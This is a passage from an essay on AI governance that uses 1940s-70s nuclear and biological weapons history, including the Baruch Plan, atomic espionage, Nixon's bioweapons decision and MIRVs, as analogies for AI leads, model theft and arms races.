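Secretary of State James Byrnes at first hoped the bomb would give the United States more power in negotiations. When it did not, he became more willing to cooperate, and in December 1945 he proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy to the Soviets, who agreed. A committee led by Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, then asked a group of experts to design a system of control.

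*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the American atomic monopoly "will inevitably disappear" and that international control would only make this happen sooner. The report's experts thought inspection alone could never be enough, so they proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. The agency would spread its plants among several countries to make a breakout less rewarding, since no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and each seized the plants on its territory.

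Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to present the American plan, made it tougher. His version returned mining and refining to private companies, and called for swift punishment of violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| Plan, 1946 | Who would control uranium | When the United States would give up its bombs |
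|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March | A UN agency | At the end of a series of stages |
| Baruch, June | Private companies, with a UN agency running only the dangerous activities | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources at the start |
| Gromyko, June | No international owner | Within three months |

Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the debate that followed a debate in name only. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the American plan was unfair to the Soviets. He thought their only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States gave up anything.

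Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team were content to fail, so they did not try harder to reach an agreement. They expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades without a deal. Critics of better security expect a secure leader to behave this way, although Baruch's team only believed that its lead was secure.

The follower did not much want a deal either. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explained that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from the bomb, and did so by refusing to be intimidated. A lead gives its holder less leverage over a follower that acts as if the lead didn't matter. Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international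 inspection in November 1946, but Holloway doubted that this meant he wanted an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Gromyko, looking back forty years later, was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviets had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

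Nobody tried the direct approach that Stimson had recommended. From Hiroshima until Baruch's speech ten months later, the American and Soviet governments discussed how to organise talks but not what to agree on. Holloway thought that a franker statement to Stalin before Hiroshima might have made later relations less hostile, but that Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko considered the bomb itself a bigger obstacle to agreement than Soviet spying. In their view, neither country could accept even a 1 percent chance that the other would cheat, according to a Times Higher Education review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame disputes over Europe, growing mistrust, and the fact that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his rule. They doubt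 that better-informed officials could have saved the talks. They think parity in both atomic and conventional forces is one of the few changes that might have, because two equal powers could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. That gives some support to the idea that a deal becomes easier when the leader loses its advantage.

### What the atomic spies passed on

The two most important spies in the Manhattan Project were physicists. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain and joined the project with the British team. Ted Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they and others supplied information including the design of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki and methods for separating the kind of uranium that can explode. Soviet agents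 collected about 10,000 pages of technical material from fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees.

The plutonium design was especially useful to the Soviets because Groves had bought up the best ore. The simpler type of bomb needs highly enriched uranium, which they could not make until 1951. They could make plutonium from the poorer ore they had, but a plutonium bomb is much more complicated, and Fuchs and Hall showed them how to build one. Stealing the design thus helped the Soviets partly get around Groves's control of the ore. A follower short of chips could similarly make up for some of the shortage by stealing methods that need less computing power.

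The theft did not immediately give the Soviets a bomb. In 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was possible, but the Soviets did nothing with it. They were busy fighting the Germans, and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's intelligence chief, suspected a trap. Later, the project's leaders were more confident in the plutonium design because it came from two separate spies. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and test almost everything again. By 1951 their atomic programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

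In a book that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so spying saved them two to three years. Gordin was less sure that spying saved any time, because checking the stolen information took so much work, but he agreed that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Checking a working design probably takes less time than inventing one, so Holloway's estimate is more plausible, although it is only an informed guess.

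The Soviets also learned a lot without spying. A few days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. Groves supported publication because it set a clear limit on what former employees could talk about, and he did not expect it to help the Soviets much. The Soviets printed 30,000 copies of a translation and used it as a guide to the problems they would have to solve.

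### Whether a balance of power kept the peace

Hall's argument for spying resembles the case for mutual exposure. In 1944, he told the Soviets that they needed to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. In 1995, after the US government had published decoded Soviet messages that identified him, he suggested that he might have helped prevent an atomic war, such as an American attack on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He thought the most dangerous time had been when only one side had the bomb.

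His motives in 1944 were less even-handed. He told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union was the only country anyone could trust with such a weapon. He wanted it to keep up with the Americans only because it could not take the bomb away from them. His later claim could still be right, whatever his motives. Some Americans did support preventive war, and a Soviet bomb made such a war more dangerous for the United States.

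The Soviet bomb may have protected China from an atomic attack, as Hall believed, but it probably also made Stalin bolder in Korea. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea because he feared that the Americans would intervene. By 1950 he had tested a bomb, and he agreed to the invasion partly because he thought the bomb would deter the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that without spying, the Korean War might have happened later or not at all.

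The United States did not slow down after it lost its monopoly. The Soviet test surprised nearly everyone in Washington and spurred the development of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the Americans tested in November 1952. The Soviets tested a comparable weapon three years later. The two countries' combined stockpile grew from more than 100 warheads in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

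The Korean War and the size of the Soviet army in Europe also pushed the Americans in the same direction. But they treated losing one lead to copying as a reason to create another, much as a company whose model has been copied hurries to release a better one.

### What the discovery of spies did to the talks

News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while American experts were working on the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on a reactor project in Canada and had given the Soviets a tiny sample of enriched uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that his exposure may have made governments less willing to hand control of atomic weapons to an international body.

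Zaidi and Dafoe agree that public and elite support for international control fell sharply after news of the spies broke, but note that historians disagree about how much it changed American policy. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Craig and Radchenko's book says Truman found that cooperating with the Soviets would be political suicide, especially once the public learned of the spies.

American planning continued despite the scandal. The committee finished its report in March, and Baruch presented his version to the UN in June. But the scandal may have affected the plan's terms. Truman chose Baruch in March largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and conservatives had just become much more worried about spies. If the scandal helped get him appointed, it contributed to a plan that was harder for the Soviets to accept. The talks faced so many other obstacles that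 they would probably have failed even without the scandal.

The discovery also made Americans angrier, but it did not make them think their lead was short. Groves still predicted a long monopoly. Theft had therefore damaged the trust an agreement would need, but had not yet given the president the main reason to want one.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The country had one of the most advanced programmes in the world, and it acted without waiting for Soviet agreement. Of the three cases, this is the best example of a leading state choosing restraint because others might copy its weapon.

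Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, made that argument during the review that led to the decision. Atomic weapons were so expensive that only a few countries could build them, which suited the United States. Biological weapons might one day kill as many people for far less money. By developing them, the Americans were showing poorer countries how to threaten the United States, while adding little to existing American power.

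This differs slightly from the shrinking-prize argument, because Meselson argued that copying could leave the United States worse off than if nobody had the weapon. A government might feel the same about an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, since the government doesn't need the help and terrorists do.

Nixon had other reasons. Germ weapons take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use them and would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The public had also turned against chemical and biological weapons, partly because of the Vietnam War and the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army testing ground in Utah the year before.

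Biological weapons had some military value. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that an aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. But Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons suggests that usefulness mattered more to his decision than the fear that other countries would copy the weapons. Other countries could copy chemical weapons too, but American commanders saw more use for them on a battlefield. In the same announcement, Nixon promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and he kept the stockpile. The fear of copying probably helped persuade him to give up biological weapons because he thought he could do without them.

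The Soviets only appeared to follow his example. In 1972 they signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but made no provision for inspections. Within two years they had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed such weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

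Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, later wrote that American double agents had fed the Soviets false reports of a secret biological programme. If so, spying may have given the Soviets a reason to continue, and it did not reassure them that the Americans had stopped.

The United States could tolerate the deception because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its most capable AI while a rival continued in secret would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

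### Missiles with several warheads

In 1968 the United States first tested missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to different targets. These are known as MIRVs, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles". The United States began deploying them in 1970, when the Soviets had nothing equivalent.

American leaders knew that this lead would not last. Critics such as Senator Edward Brooke warned that the Soviets would build MIRVs too, and wanted to stop the tests while there was still time. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird treated the shrinking lead as a reason to hurry. He suggested that a three-warhead missile the Soviets were testing might already be as good as the American MIRVs, although American intelligence analysts disagreed.

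MIRVs also had practical advantages. The Soviets were building missile defences around Moscow, and more warheads would overwhelm them. Adding warheads to existing missiles was cheaper than building more missiles. The Pentagon therefore expected MIRVs to be useful even after the Soviets had them.

At arms talks in 1970, the Americans and the Soviets each proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles that suited their own position. The Americans, who were well into their tests, offered to ban further tests and deployment, but only if inspectors were allowed on Soviet territory, which they knew the Soviets would refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but wanted to allow tests so that they could catch up. Neither side tried very hard to find a compromise. The agreements they signed in 1972 restricted missile defences and the number of missile launchers, but did not limit how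 many warheads each missile could carry.

The Soviets tested their first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. They did most of the work themselves. In 1972 the US government let a company in Vermont sell them machines for grinding tiny precision bearings. Critics later claimed that the machines had made Soviet missiles more accurate, but it is unclear how much they helped.

Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, and some could carry ten warheads. Putting more warheads on each missile made it more tempting to attack first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker must aim two warheads at each enemy missile to be fairly sure of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all of them can target only half of its enemy's missiles. If every missile carries ten, it can target all 1,000 by firing 200. By the late 1970s, many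 American strategists feared that the Soviets could destroy most American land-based missiles with such an attack. Kissinger had said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs (warheads that share a missile but can hit separate targets) before the United States deployed them.

In 1979 the two countries agreed to limit how many missiles with MIRVs each could have. The US Senate never ratified the agreement, although both governments said they would respect it. So the leader did accept limits after the follower had caught up, which fits the view that exposure helps. But by then both sides had thousands of the warheads, which an agreement nine years earlier might have prevented.

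A test ban would also have been fairly simple to verify before either country had perfected multiple-warhead missiles, because each could watch the other's tests from a distance. But once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could see how many warheads it carried. For a similar reason, Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### How AI differs from these weapons

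Nixon could end the US biological weapons programme with an order because the government owned it. Companies, not the government, own the leading AI models, and they can sell access to them. AI is therefore much harder to give up than biological weapons, which no general was keen to use. It is more like MIRVs, which American leaders wanted even though they knew the Soviets would soon have them.

AI spies may also have different motives from the atomic spies, most of whom acted out of political belief. Only the most committed would risk decades in prison or execution. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that more AI spies will work for money, because penalties are lower in the private sector. Others might spy for their country, or because they believe that everyone should be able to use software freely. An employee who thinks a balance of power is safer could also pass on secrets,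 as Hall did. Strict vetting risks sending skilled people to a rival. The United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen after unproven accusations of spying, and he went on to build China's missiles.

In the 1940s, many Americans believed that the Soviets would have a bomb as soon as they stole a single "atomic secret". Scientists explained, without much success, that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was building the industry. A leading AI model is much closer to being such a secret. The Soviets had the plutonium design by 1945 and still needed four years to test a bomb, but a thief with enough suitable chips could be running a stolen model within days. The victim would therefore have far less time to notice the theft and start talks before the thief could use the model. Unlike with a bomb, the thief could also use the model to develop its successor,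 and so might not have to steal again.

The superpowers probably found it easier to accept limits in the 1970s because each was sure it could strike back after any attack, so further warheads added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Two countries with equally good models may therefore find it harder to stop building better ones than two countries with enough missiles to destroy each other would find it to stop adding missiles.
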